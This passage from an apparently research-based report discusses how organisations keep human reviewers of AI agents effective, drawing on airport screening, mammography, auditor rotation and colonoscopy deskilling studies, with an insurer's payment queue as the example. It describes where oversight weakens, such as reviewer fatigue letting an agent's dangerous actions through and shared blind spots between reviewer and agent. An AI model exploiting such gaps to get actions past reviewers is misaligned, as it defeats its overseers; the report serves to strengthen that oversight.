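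Everyone who clicked saw the training page, so this study can't separate the effect of the mistake from that of the training. It also isn't a trial, and its estimates depend on statistical adjustments. But together with the 15-month experiment, it makes a harmful effect harder to dismiss.

### Whether AI reviewers would do better

Reviewing AI output differs from reading email in two ways that should help. Employees open email while trying to do something else, but an insurance reviewer's job is to check payments, so a planted one doesn't interrupt their work. Reviewers can also get feedback several times a day instead of once a month.

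The misses may also have different causes. After their 2024 trial, Lain and colleagues saw phishing as a problem of attention, because even the people who failed most often said the training told them nothing new. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, many people who missed a defect had checked the code but didn't know what to test. A lesson would help them more than it would help someone who knows what a phishing email looks like and clicked in a hurry.

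These are reasons for optimism rather than evidence. The insurer could test the claim by planting errors in the work of a random half of its reviewers for several months, then having someone re-examine ordinary payments from both halves. If 2% of payments are wrong, distinguishing a hit rate of 80% from 60% would take about 4,000 re-examined payments from each half, and distinguishing 80% from 70% would take about 14,500. Comparing scores on planted errors would take much less work, but it wouldn't be enough to test the claim, because the half that sees planted errors every day has had practice at finding them.

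### Deceiving staff

Seeded failures deceive the people they test, and staff may resent that or stop trusting their employer. The content of a test can also cause trouble by itself. In the 15-month phishing experiment, the company planned a ninth email that imitated fraud in a chief executive's name, but cancelled it after it caused internal confusion.

Resentment doesn't seem inevitable. In the 2024 trial, Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests, and heard mostly positive views. After the trial, the company explained the experiment to participants and let them withdraw their data, and only 14 did. However, the interviewees were volunteers from about 200 employees the company had invited. The company had also run phishing tests for years, so a workforce new to such tests may react differently.

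Airports partly address the objection by announcing the programme but not the individual tests, so reviewers know what they have agreed to. Hunter and colleagues also recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose and prevent people from drawing the wrong lesson. Employers should not tell reviewers that they missed items that never existed. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which this kind of false feedback led people to find more of the real targets. But an employer that used it would be falsifying its staff's performance records, and could not produce the missed item if someone asked to see it.

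### Choosing a response to a miss

A single miss is weak evidence about a reviewer, so the response should start small and escalate only as evidence accumulates. The table shows how the insurer might set its triggers, using the 70% pass mark from the earlier example and the numbers of tests needed for a reliable score.

| Response | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Instant feedback | Every planted error, caught or missed |
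| A break | Two misses in one day |
| Retraining | A hit rate below 70% over 200 tests |
| Removal from the queue | A hit rate still below 70% over 400 tests after retraining |

**Instant feedback.** Feedback generally improves performance on monitoring tasks, although Diaz and Hancock, in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, note that it is unclear whether it informs people or merely motivates them. The phishing trials suggest that the feedback message should state plainly that the payment was a test and that nobody had intercepted a real error, because some employees took the training page as proof that the company was protecting them. The message should also be short enough to absorb in ten seconds, for example by showing the planted account number beside the correct one.

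The message should then give the reviewer something to do. Hydari and colleagues found that repeat clicking largely disappeared after training pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or that explained how scams exploit emotions and mental shortcuts. Pages that marked up the suspicious parts of the email slightly increased repeat clicking. Each campaign had its own email and page, so differences between the emails may explain some of these results. The insurer could ask the reviewer to open the policy record and find the expiry date before moving on. This takes seconds and is harder to dismiss than a paragraph of advice.

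Reviewers should also be told when they catch a seeded failure. In the 15-month phishing experiment, employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of this feedback, because the researchers included people who had reported only harmless emails in the group without it.

Each message also teaches reviewers what a test looks like, and they may learn to spot the test instead of the error. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, guarded against this by never sending anyone the same email twice and by varying when emails were sent. Hydari and colleagues found that people who clicked were especially likely to click again when the next email used similar tricks, which suggests that people don't automatically learn to recognize even similar tests. The risk of learning only the tests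 is greater for a reviewer who sees 20 planted errors a week. If reviewers' scores on planted errors rise but re-examined payments show that they still miss at least as many real errors, they have probably learned to spot the tests.

Reece notes that after a short rest people return to their initial level of detection and then decline again. A break therefore helps a tired reviewer but won't change how often they expect to see an error. Two misses in a day may be due to chance rather than tiredness. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors and meets four a day will miss at least two on 18% of days, or nearly once a week, so some breaks will be unnecessary. That is acceptable because a break takes only 15 minutes, provided that nobody records it as a failing. If misses cluster late in the day across the whole team, the schedule is the problem.

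**Retraining.** EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score poorly, but the phishing trials give little reason to expect such training to help much. In the 2024 trial, compulsory training for employees who had failed twice brought no significant improvement. At UC San Diego Health, people who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course clicked on phishing links about as often as people who had taken it a year earlier.

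Retraining can look more effective than it is, because people with unusually low scores tend to score higher next time anyway. Suppose the team averages 80% and a reviewer scores 60% on 20 tests, a gap of 20 points. With a reliability of 0.32, the best guess for that person's next score without training is 80 − 0.32 × 20, or about 74%. A manager who sends everyone with a low score on a course will see most of them improve and credit the course. To find out whether the course works, the insurer can send a random half of those below the threshold now and the other half two months later, and compare the two groups' scores before the second group takes it.

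The course should also match the cause of the misses. If the reviewer also misses lapsed policies in a practice session, when there is plenty of time and errors are common, they probably need to learn how to read a policy. If they catch lapsed policies in practice but miss them in the live queue, another lesson on policies is unlikely to help. For people who keep following faulty AI advice after a warning, Hunter and colleagues propose a course on checklists and guided reflection, which is aimed at missing errors in live work that the reviewer can catch in practice.

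**Removal from duty.** At UC San Diego Health, 10% of employees clicked on a fake email in the first month, but 56% had clicked on at least one by the eighth month. A rule that removed people after one miss would eventually remove most of the workforce, including many who were no worse than their colleagues. But Hydari and colleagues found that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, which suggests that some stay weaker than others whatever the training. Moving such a person to other work protects customers if the replacement is better.

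Collecting 400 tests takes months. In the meantime, a second person can re-check the reviewer's approvals, which limits the harm and produces evidence about real errors. That evidence would be a fairer basis for the decision than planted errors alone.

### Paying for scores

An organisation that scores each reviewer could tie pay to the scores, and there is some support for doing so. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in a laboratory task. Older results were inconsistent. Reece describes one experiment in which raising the penalty for mistakes changed how readily people reported a signal, and two in which payoffs made no difference. One of those two offered $25 to the person with the most points after eight days, which she thought would motivate only the very competitive.

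The closest workplace test of rewards is the 2024 phishing trial, in which some employees could win a box of chocolate for correctly reporting a fake email. The offer improved neither their reporting nor their resistance to later emails. A larger prize might have done more, but it would also have given people more reason to game the tests. A reviewer paid for each planted error caught can earn more by rejecting anything doubtful, or by sharing tips with colleagues about what the tests look like. Subtracting points for false alarms discourages needless rejections but doesn't stop reviewers from sharing tips.

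A bonus would also partly reward luck, even if it were based on 100 tests. UC San Diego Health assured staff that their results would not affect their employment. The insurer should likewise promise that results will not affect pay, and state in advance that they can change a reviewer's duties only under the retraining and removal rules.

### When most of the team misses the same error

Sometimes the right response to missed tests is to examine the test or the review screen rather than the reviewer. If ten reviewers who usually miss one planted error in five all face the same forged policy, six or more of them would miss it by chance less than 1% of the time. When that many do miss it, the forgery may be unusually hard to spot, or the screen may hide the evidence.

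The 15-month phishing experiment suggests that a change to the screen can prevent many mistakes. Some employees saw a short warning above the fake emails saying that the message looked suspicious. They took the dangerous step 998 times, compared with 2,994 times in an equally large group without warnings. With a more detailed warning that listed the reasons for suspicion, the number was 893, which was not significantly lower. Both warnings reduced dangerous steps far more than any training did in these trials.

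However, the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, never on legitimate ones that looked odd, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In an approval queue, a flag such as "new bank account" would also appear on many sound payments, and reviewers might start ignoring it. The insurer should test the flag on both sound and faulty payments before relying on it.

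If reviewers still miss the error, Hunter and colleagues suggest adding fail-safes to the decision or having the AI explain its reasoning. If the AI regularly makes dangerous mistakes that its users don't catch, their last resort is to stop using it for that work.

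## Rotating reviewers within a shift

Giving a reviewer a break after two missed tests helps only after errors have got through. Rotation within a shift is meant to end each spell of reviewing before detection falls. Airports have done this for years, and several research teams have used planted threats to test whether the usual 20-minute interval is right.

### Where the 20-minute rule comes from

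Buser and colleagues report that screeners at the European airport with four years of data on planted threats moved between four checkpoint positions about every 20 minutes. Checkpoint staff watch the X-ray screen, tell passengers how to prepare their bags, check people at the metal detector and search bags by hand. Under the European Commission's regulation, screeners should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. For checked baggage, these limits apply only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

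The limit doesn't seem to come from research on X-ray screening. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) traces it to laboratory experiments on vigilance, but its only source is a conversation with an airport security expert. US screeners work in sessions of up to 30 minutes, and *Determining the optimal time on X-ray analysis for transportation security officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues) says the origin of that limit is also unclear.

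### What happens when screeners carry on

Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, analysed data on planted threats from one airport, where screeners worked for up to 30 minutes at a time. They divided the sessions at the median pace of 5.4 images a minute. The hit rate stayed level in the slower sessions. In the faster ones, it started to fall after about ten minutes, according to *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA. Buser and colleagues (2023) report that it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, which means the share of threats missed more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

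In a later Swiss study of much longer spells, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) gave 71 professional screeners an hour of simulated screening, with or without a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Each screener took the test twice, once with a threat in every eighth bag and once in every second bag. Detection didn't fall over the hour in either group. The screeners without breaks reported more distress, although the averages were low in both groups (1.7 without breaks and 1.4 with them, on a scale from 1 to 5).

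That result may be too favourable. Threats were far more common than at a real checkpoint, and the screeners knew they were being tested. The 2023 study measured screeners doing real work in a quiet room near a checkpoint. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to sessions of either up to 60 minutes or up to 20, and compared 22 from the first group with 19 from the second over four months. The two groups caught almost the same share of planted threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell significantly only when screeners worked fast, as they did on about 15% of images. The researchers suggested considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

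However, screeners in the longer group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the data from later minutes come disproportionately from people who felt able to continue. The analysis also included only 6,332 planted threats. It estimated a small decline at an average pace, but the data were too few to distinguish that from no decline.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) used about a hundred times as much data, covering 642,035 planted threats and 1,482 screeners. Detection did decline within ordinary sessions of about 20 minutes, and the decline was steeper at a faster pace. The published model implies a fall of roughly one percentage point over a session. Differences between screeners were much larger. By the same model, a screener one standard deviation below average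 would catch about 80% of threats, and a screener one standard deviation above average would catch about 92%.

### Why the airport studies disagree

CASRA suggested three reasons why screeners' performance did not decline over an hour in the laboratory, when Meuter and Lacherez had found a decline: the room was quieter, the screeners knew they were being tested, and they worked at a different airport. Later data from Latscha and colleagues count against the first reason. People caught about one percentage point more threats in a quiet room than at the checkpoint, but their hit rate fell just as fast.

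Pace matters in all the fieldwork, but there is no fixed number of images per minute at which performance starts to decline. The published averages imply that the Swiss screeners in the longer group of the 2023 study viewed about seven images a minute. Meuter and Lacherez would have counted that as fast, yet these screeners showed no clear decline. Differences in the bags, the machines and the freedom to stop may explain this. The insurer can reasonably expect long spells to do more harm on busy days, but it shouldn't copy either the 5.4 images or the 20 minutes.

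### Mammograms and radar

The largest study of time on task in real work found no significant loss of detection. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, examined the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. They counted the cases each expert had read since a break of at least 20 minutes, up to 200. Reading that many would take most experts more than two hours.

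Experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case, and their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The rate at which they found cancers didn't change significantly. Easier cases late in the session don't explain the drop in recalls, because in half of the original trial two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

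Even a study this large leaves some doubt, because cancers are rare. Compounded over 200 cases, its margin of error ranges from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding a cancer to a slight rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, in which the rate of detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases and the rate of false alarms fell by 19%. In both countries, the readers seem to have become more willing to call a mammogram normal, which led to some missed cancers in Norway but had little visible effect on cancer detection in England.

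Results from radar are mixed too. In a wartime report, operators detected less after 30 minutes of searching for submarines or 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. A later study mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think mammogram readers keep performing well partly because they set their own pace and the image stays on screen. The insurer's reviewers also set their own pace, and items in their approval queue don't disappear, so they can probably work for longer than 20 minutes. People who watch an agent act in real time may need shorter spells.

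### A change of task or a rest

The European rule treats a change of task and a rest alike because both keep the screener away from images. But they are different remedies, and none of these studies compared them. In the 2023 field study, screeners ended a session by taking a break or moving to another position, and the analysis didn't separate the two.

Theories of why detection falls have conflicting implications for rotation. If monotony is the cause, switching to any different task should help, but if attention gets depleted, switching to a demanding task might not. The airport data fit neither theory well. Hit rates fell most when screeners were busy, which monotony wouldn't predict, and screeners sped up as they went on, which is hard to explain by depletion. Buser and colleagues favour a third theory, in which people unconsciously search less thoroughly to save effort.

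In an experiment described in the same paper, novices who screened for an hour did equally well with ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes, five-minute breaks every 20 minutes or breaks whenever they wanted. This suggests the exact schedule matters little, at least over a single hour. The distress reported in the laboratory study is a separate reason to give breaks, even if detection stays level.

For the insurer, moving a reviewer from one approval queue to another is the weakest kind of rotation, because the reviewer is still judging an agent's drafts. Phoning claimants or assessing a claim without the agent would be a real change of activity. The schedule should include rest breaks as well as rotation, because changing tasks doesn't replace rest.

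### When each request tires the reviewer

Minutes may be the wrong unit when approval requests arrive in bursts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, counts requests instead. In this model, a safety filter lets some of an agent's actions through and sends the rest to a person. Each request uses up some of the attention needed to judge later ones. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

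r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of those at the 50th request, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions of a coding agent and varied how many the filter sent for review. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the filter sent everything. Past a certain point, extra routine requests tired the reviewer so much that more dangerous actions got through overall, despite the extra checks. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% of actions.

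The model does not include rests. The table is based on the added, generous assumption that a change of task restores the reviewer completely. It applies the formula to the insurance reviewer's 200 payments a day, with a capacity of 25 and errors spread evenly.

| Requests per spell | Spells per day | Bad payments caught |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 38% |
| 100 | 2 | 56% |
| 50 | 4 | 87% |
| 25 | 8 | 100% |

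The fatigue curve is an assumption, as Turan acknowledges, and no human reviewer took part. Turan measured only how a language model scored the risk of the 125 actions, compared with labels written by one person. The finding that reviewing everything is less safe follows from the assumed curve. If reviewers did tire as the curve assumes, a limit on requests per spell would be one of the most effective safeguards available.

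Real reviewers don't follow the model closely. The mammogram readers showed no such collapse over 200 cases. Anthropic's testers did get worse as they went through more prompts, but even their early catch rate was far below the perfect rate the model assumes. The table therefore shows why a limit might matter, but not where to set it. Airport screeners' hit rates depended on both time and pace, so the insurer could end a spell after a set number of minutes or requests, whichever comes first.

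### Choosing the interval from your own data

Speed and colleagues propose testing screeners to find the best session length and how much it varies between people. An organisation with seeded failures already has most of what it needs to do this:

1. For a trial period, schedule spells longer than the expected limit, such as 90 minutes. If every spell ends after 30 minutes, nobody can learn what happens at 60.
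2. Start spells at different times of day, so that tiredness late in the afternoon doesn't look like tiredness late in a spell.
3. Plant failures at random points in each spell, with the same mix of types and difficulty early and late.
4. For each planted failure and clean item, record the minutes since the spell began, the number of requests so far and the reviewer's decision.
5. Plot the team's hit rate and false alarm rate for each 15-minute block. The second rate helps show whether reviewers have become readier to approve or less able to spot errors.
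6. Schedule the change at the end of the last block before the hit rate drops, then repeat the exercise when the agent or the workload changes.

Reviewers should be free to stop early, but the plot should leave out the spells they cut short. Otherwise the later blocks will contain data only from reviewers who felt fresh enough to continue.

A team of ten reviewers who each meet 20 seeded failures a week produces 200 results, or about 33 for each of the six blocks. Telling an 80% catch rate from a 70% one takes about 290 results per block, which the team would collect in about nine weeks and a single reviewer in more than a year and a half. The insurer should therefore set one maximum spell for the whole team and let anyone stop sooner. In the 2023 field study, the screeners who answered a survey put the ideal spell at 32 minutes on average, but their answers varied widely.

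With more data, the insurer could fit a model like the one that Latscha and colleagues used:

log-odds of a catch = a + b₁ × minutes + b₂ × pace + b₃ × minutes × pace + reviewer + session

Here a is a constant, and the last two terms allow for differences between people and between sessions. If pace is measured from its average, a negative b₁ means that detection falls over a spell worked at an average pace, and a negative b₃ means that it falls faster on busy days. The model assumes a steady slope and can miss a sudden drop after an hour, so the plot should come first.

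### Weighing detection against changeover time

Shorter spells mean more changeovers. Suppose the trial finds hit rates of 82%, 82%, 80%, 78%, 70% and 62% in the six blocks, and that each changeover wastes five minutes while people close files and log in elsewhere. With 20 bad payments a week and a 35-hour week of reviewing and changeovers, the choice looks like this:

| Length of spell | Average hit rate | Bad payments missed per week | Time lost per week |
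|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 82% | 3.6 | 5.0 hours |
| 60 minutes | 80.5% | 3.9 | 2.7 hours |
| 90 minutes | 75.7% | 4.9 | 1.8 hours |

Shortening the spell from 90 minutes to 60 adds about 50 minutes of lost time a week and stops roughly one more bad payment a week. Shortening it again to 30 adds a further 2.3 hours a week and stops one more bad payment about every three weeks, which is nearly eight hours of lost time for each payment stopped. The insurer should choose 60 minutes unless a bad payment is very expensive.

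Very short spells may have another drawback, because people need time to settle in. Buser (2023) reports in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that screeners in the laboratory study became slightly better at telling threats from harmless bags after the first 20 minutes. The English mammogram readers recalled more women just after a break, with no clear gain in cancers found. A reviewer who changes task every 15 minutes might spend much of the day still settling in. The timer should also let reviewers finish the claim in front of them, since a colleague who takes over a half-read file has to start again or trust an unfinished check.

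## Rotating assignments over months and keeping unaided skill

Some organisations also move people between assignments every few months or years to deal with problems that build up slowly, such as a reviewer coming to trust an agent after working with it for two years. Changing tasks every hour does little to reduce that trust.

An insurance reviewer who makes 200 decisions a day sees more than 40,000 of an agent's payments in a year and becomes familiar with its habits. This makes the work faster, but also makes it easier to approve anything that looks normal. The reviewer may also get to know the team that runs the agent and become reluctant to send work back. Colleagues who trained together and share a queue may overlook the same errors. People who only check drafts gradually lose the skill they need to judge them, as Bainbridge warned.

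In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose moving overseers between tasks, and between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task. No published study appears to have tested either kind of rotation on people who review AI agents. The case for rotation rests on evidence from other fields, mainly financial auditing and medicine.

### When colleagues miss the same errors

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers did worst on the commands that the classifier also missed. Colleagues can share blind spots in the same way. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for AI systems that write and test software, and the same formula works for two human reviewers:

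share of errors both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two insurance reviewers each miss 20% of faulty payments. If their misses were unrelated, 4% would get past both. But if half the faulty payments are easy to catch and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, 6.25% get past both.

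Suppose someone from the fraud team replaces the second reviewer. The newcomer also misses 20% of errors overall, but finds the first reviewer's hard errors easy and the easy ones hard. Only 1.75% of errors then get past both reviewers. Rotation can therefore reduce shared blind spots, but only if the newcomer has a different background, so swapping two people who took the same training course may achieve nothing.

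Ghanem also suggests measuring whether a checker shares blind spots with the system it checks by dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A reviewer who misses 30% of the agent's real errors and 20% of planted errors written by claims experts has a ratio of 1.5. The planted errors may simply have been easier to catch, so the ratio is most useful for comparing groups. If it is higher for long-serving reviewers than for newcomers to the same queue, the long-serving reviewers have probably picked up the agent's blind spots.

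### The rules for auditors

Auditors check a company's accounts year after year, and the company pays them. US and EU regulators worry that a long relationship makes auditors less sceptical, but have chosen different remedies.

In the US, the lead partner on an audit and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, must leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five, though their firm can continue indefinitely. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, explain that the limit for lead partners was seven years, with two years away, until Congress tightened the law after Enron collapsed. Other partners on the team can still serve for seven years and then spend two away, according to Treasury & Risk's *a new spin for audit* (2011).

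The EU also requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). The limit can rise to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

PwC (2003) reproduces an answer from the regulator's staff on how the US rule treats a lead partner who joins a new audit firm and keeps the same client. The years at the old firm still count, because the aim is a fresh look at the client. An insurer should likewise count the time a reviewer has spent with an AI system, not in a particular team. Moving a reviewer between two agents that run on the same underlying model may bring little change, because their errors may look alike.

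One of the main reasons to rotate auditors is that the companies they audit pay them. An AI agent doesn't pay its reviewer, but a similar conflict of interest arises if the reviewer belongs to a department whose targets depend on quick approvals. In that case, Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the roles so that the person who checks the output doesn't benefit from approving it.

### Whether a new auditor finds more

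Gipper and colleagues had the most complete data, from the US audit regulator. They studied 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, with 3,852 changes of lead partner. They tracked audit quality over a partner's five years with a client, using measures such as regulators' inspection findings, reported weaknesses in companies' financial controls, and accruals (the accounting entries that depend most on managers' judgement). Almost none of the measures got better or worse with the partner's tenure. The tests could have detected a yearly change in accruals of less than 0.1% of a company's assets, so the lack of a result doesn't seem to be due to too little data.

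The exception was restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Companies announced more of them in the two years after a new partner arrived. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found the same pattern in a different sample. New misstatements were as common as before, but companies discovered and announced more old ones. So a new partner seems to find errors the previous one missed, without preventing more errors in later accounts.

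Another US study, *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2020), is less favourable. It found that material misstatements may become more likely after a forced change of audit partner, particularly when the audit firm is also fairly new to the client. The researchers searched 1.3 million company filings and found only 171 changes to study, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). They urged caution because misstatements are rare.

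By contrast, Lennox, Wu and Zhang found better audits in China in the years immediately around a forced change of partner (*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*). They measured quality by the adjustments that auditors made to companies' accounts, which comes closer to counting errors caught than the American measures do.

The US studies can't show what would happen without rotation, because every partner in them left after five years at most. Five years may be short enough to prevent complacency, as Gipper and colleagues suggest, or complacency may never have been a serious problem. The five-year limit also doesn't transfer to AI review, because an auditor signs off a client's accounts once a year, while the insurance reviewer judges the agent's work 200 times a day.

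### What changing the whole firm costs

Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, so it has the longest record of mandatory rotation. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that new firms spent 17% more hours than normal on the first year's audit. They charged 16% less that year but more than recovered the discount through later fees. Audited earnings were of lower quality in a new firm's first three years than in later ones.

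*Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality* (Cameran and Prencipe, 2016) also covers Italy and reports that auditors became more cautious in the last three years before they had to leave. Both results could mean that auditors need years to learn a client's business. But auditors also have a reason to be careful when they know a rival will soon inspect their work, and this could also explain the improvement in China before a change of auditor.

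Italy added mandatory rotation of audit partners in 2006. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, describes a later study with Jo Horton and Gilad Livne that separated the effects of partner rotation and firm rotation. Changing the partner appeared to improve audits, and changing the firm as well added nothing. But changing the partner might help only because the firm must also leave eventually, so the study doesn't settle whether firm rotation is needed.

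American data also suggest that larger changes do more damage. When US companies switched audit firms, Gipper and colleagues found that inspectors were more likely to report a fault in the new firm's first audit. Replacing the lead and review partners together was more disruptive than replacing one of them. Even a single change is disruptive. Audit hours rose in the first year under a new lead partner and then fell steadily, and *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* found that audit reports came out later. That study found higher fees just after a change, while Gipper and colleagues found lower ones, but fees also depend on how hard the client bargains.

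### Keeping what people know

If an insurer moved its whole payments team on the same day, nobody reviewing the agent's drafts would know which odd-looking ones are normal. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, EU law guards against this in auditing by requiring firms to rotate their most senior auditors in phases, as individuals rather than as an entire team.

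Overlapping terms also help. At large audit clients, the new partner often starts before the old one leaves in order to watch them work, which is called shadowing. Gipper and colleagues found signs of this in records of partners' hours. At large clients, partners as a group worked more hours in the outgoing partner's final year, and the new partner's hours didn't jump in their first year. At smaller clients, the records showed no sign of shadowing, and the new partner had to work extra hours after the change. Shadowing therefore seems to let new partners do more of their learning while someone who knows the client is still there to answer questions.

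A newcomer who learns the job by shadowing the outgoing reviewer will also learn which warning signs that reviewer ignores, which is a particular problem in AI review. The newcomer should therefore decide each case before seeing the outgoing reviewer's decision, and then discuss any differences with them.

Teams may get some of the benefit of rotation without reassigning anyone. In the US studies, the clearest gain from a new partner was finding old errors, and a second reviewer can look for those by re-examining a sample of approved items. To stay independent, as Ghanem also stresses, the second reviewer must work without seeing the agent's draft or the first decision. Reviewers should also know that a colleague will re-examine some of their approvals, since auditors may do better work when they expect a successor to look at it.

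The insurer should also record why each reviewer moved. Gipper and colleagues found that restatements were more common in the year before a partner left early without an obvious reason such as retirement. Audit firms had probably removed some of those partners for poor work. If the insurer mixes scheduled moves with removals, rotation will look more effective than it is, because a weak reviewer's replacement will usually do better.

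### A drop in unaided detection in Poland

The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors used to such a tool found fewer adenomas when it was off.

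Four Polish centres introduced the AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. It turned on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The study covered 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex changed the result little.

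There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. The study compared two periods and didn't randomise exposure to AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload could explain the drop. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Two centres started with unusually high detection rates and had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results had partly been luck. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient didn't change.

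Another reason for caution is that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on the days with AI, below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. AI generally raises detection in randomised trials. A fall despite using it could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were busier. It could also mean that the doctors had become less attentive on all days and the tool only partly made up for it.

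If the tool did cause the drop, simply rotating between aided and unaided work may not be enough to preserve unaided skill. Doctors did 47% of the later colonoscopies without AI, far more unaided practice than most companies would schedule, and their unaided detection still fell.

### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

In a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 Norwegian doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

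| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. Once they no longer had it, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced doctors' higher detection rate in the last phase mostly disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, because those with low detection rates did few of the colonoscopies in that phase.

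The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so what they learned along the way could have hidden any skill they lost to AI. On average, the last phase came about 10 months after the first for the experienced doctors and 17 months for the less experienced ones. That is a particular concern for the less experienced group, some of whom also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

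Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This would fit a change in effort better than a loss of ability, and Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors who grow used to AI become less focused without it. Eye-tracking research cited by both teams found that doctors' eyes moved less when the tool was on.

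Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura's team, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. Three years of extra experience could have produced that improvement, so the study has the same weakness as the Norwegian one.

None of the three studies compared doctors who had scheduled unaided practice with doctors who had none, so they can't show whether such practice prevents skill loss. Finding a growth on a screen is also a quick visual judgement, whereas working out whether a policy covers a burst pipe depends more on knowledge, which may fade at a different speed.

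### Making unaided practice worth the time

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, partly so that an organisation always has someone who understands the work well enough to oversee it. The Polish results suggest that just switching the AI off may not be enough. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so days without AI provide practice but little correction.

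At the insurer, a reviewer could spend half a day each week assessing claims from the original documents, with the agent's draft hidden. At 15 minutes a claim, the reviewer would get through 14 claims in three and a half hours. Twelve could be payments that colleagues approved earlier in the week, so the session would also provide the blind second look. The other two could be planted claims that the insurer shouldn't pay, such as one on a lapsed policy. After each decision, the reviewer would see the agent's draft and the colleague's decision, or the answer key for a planted claim. A third person would settle any disagreement.

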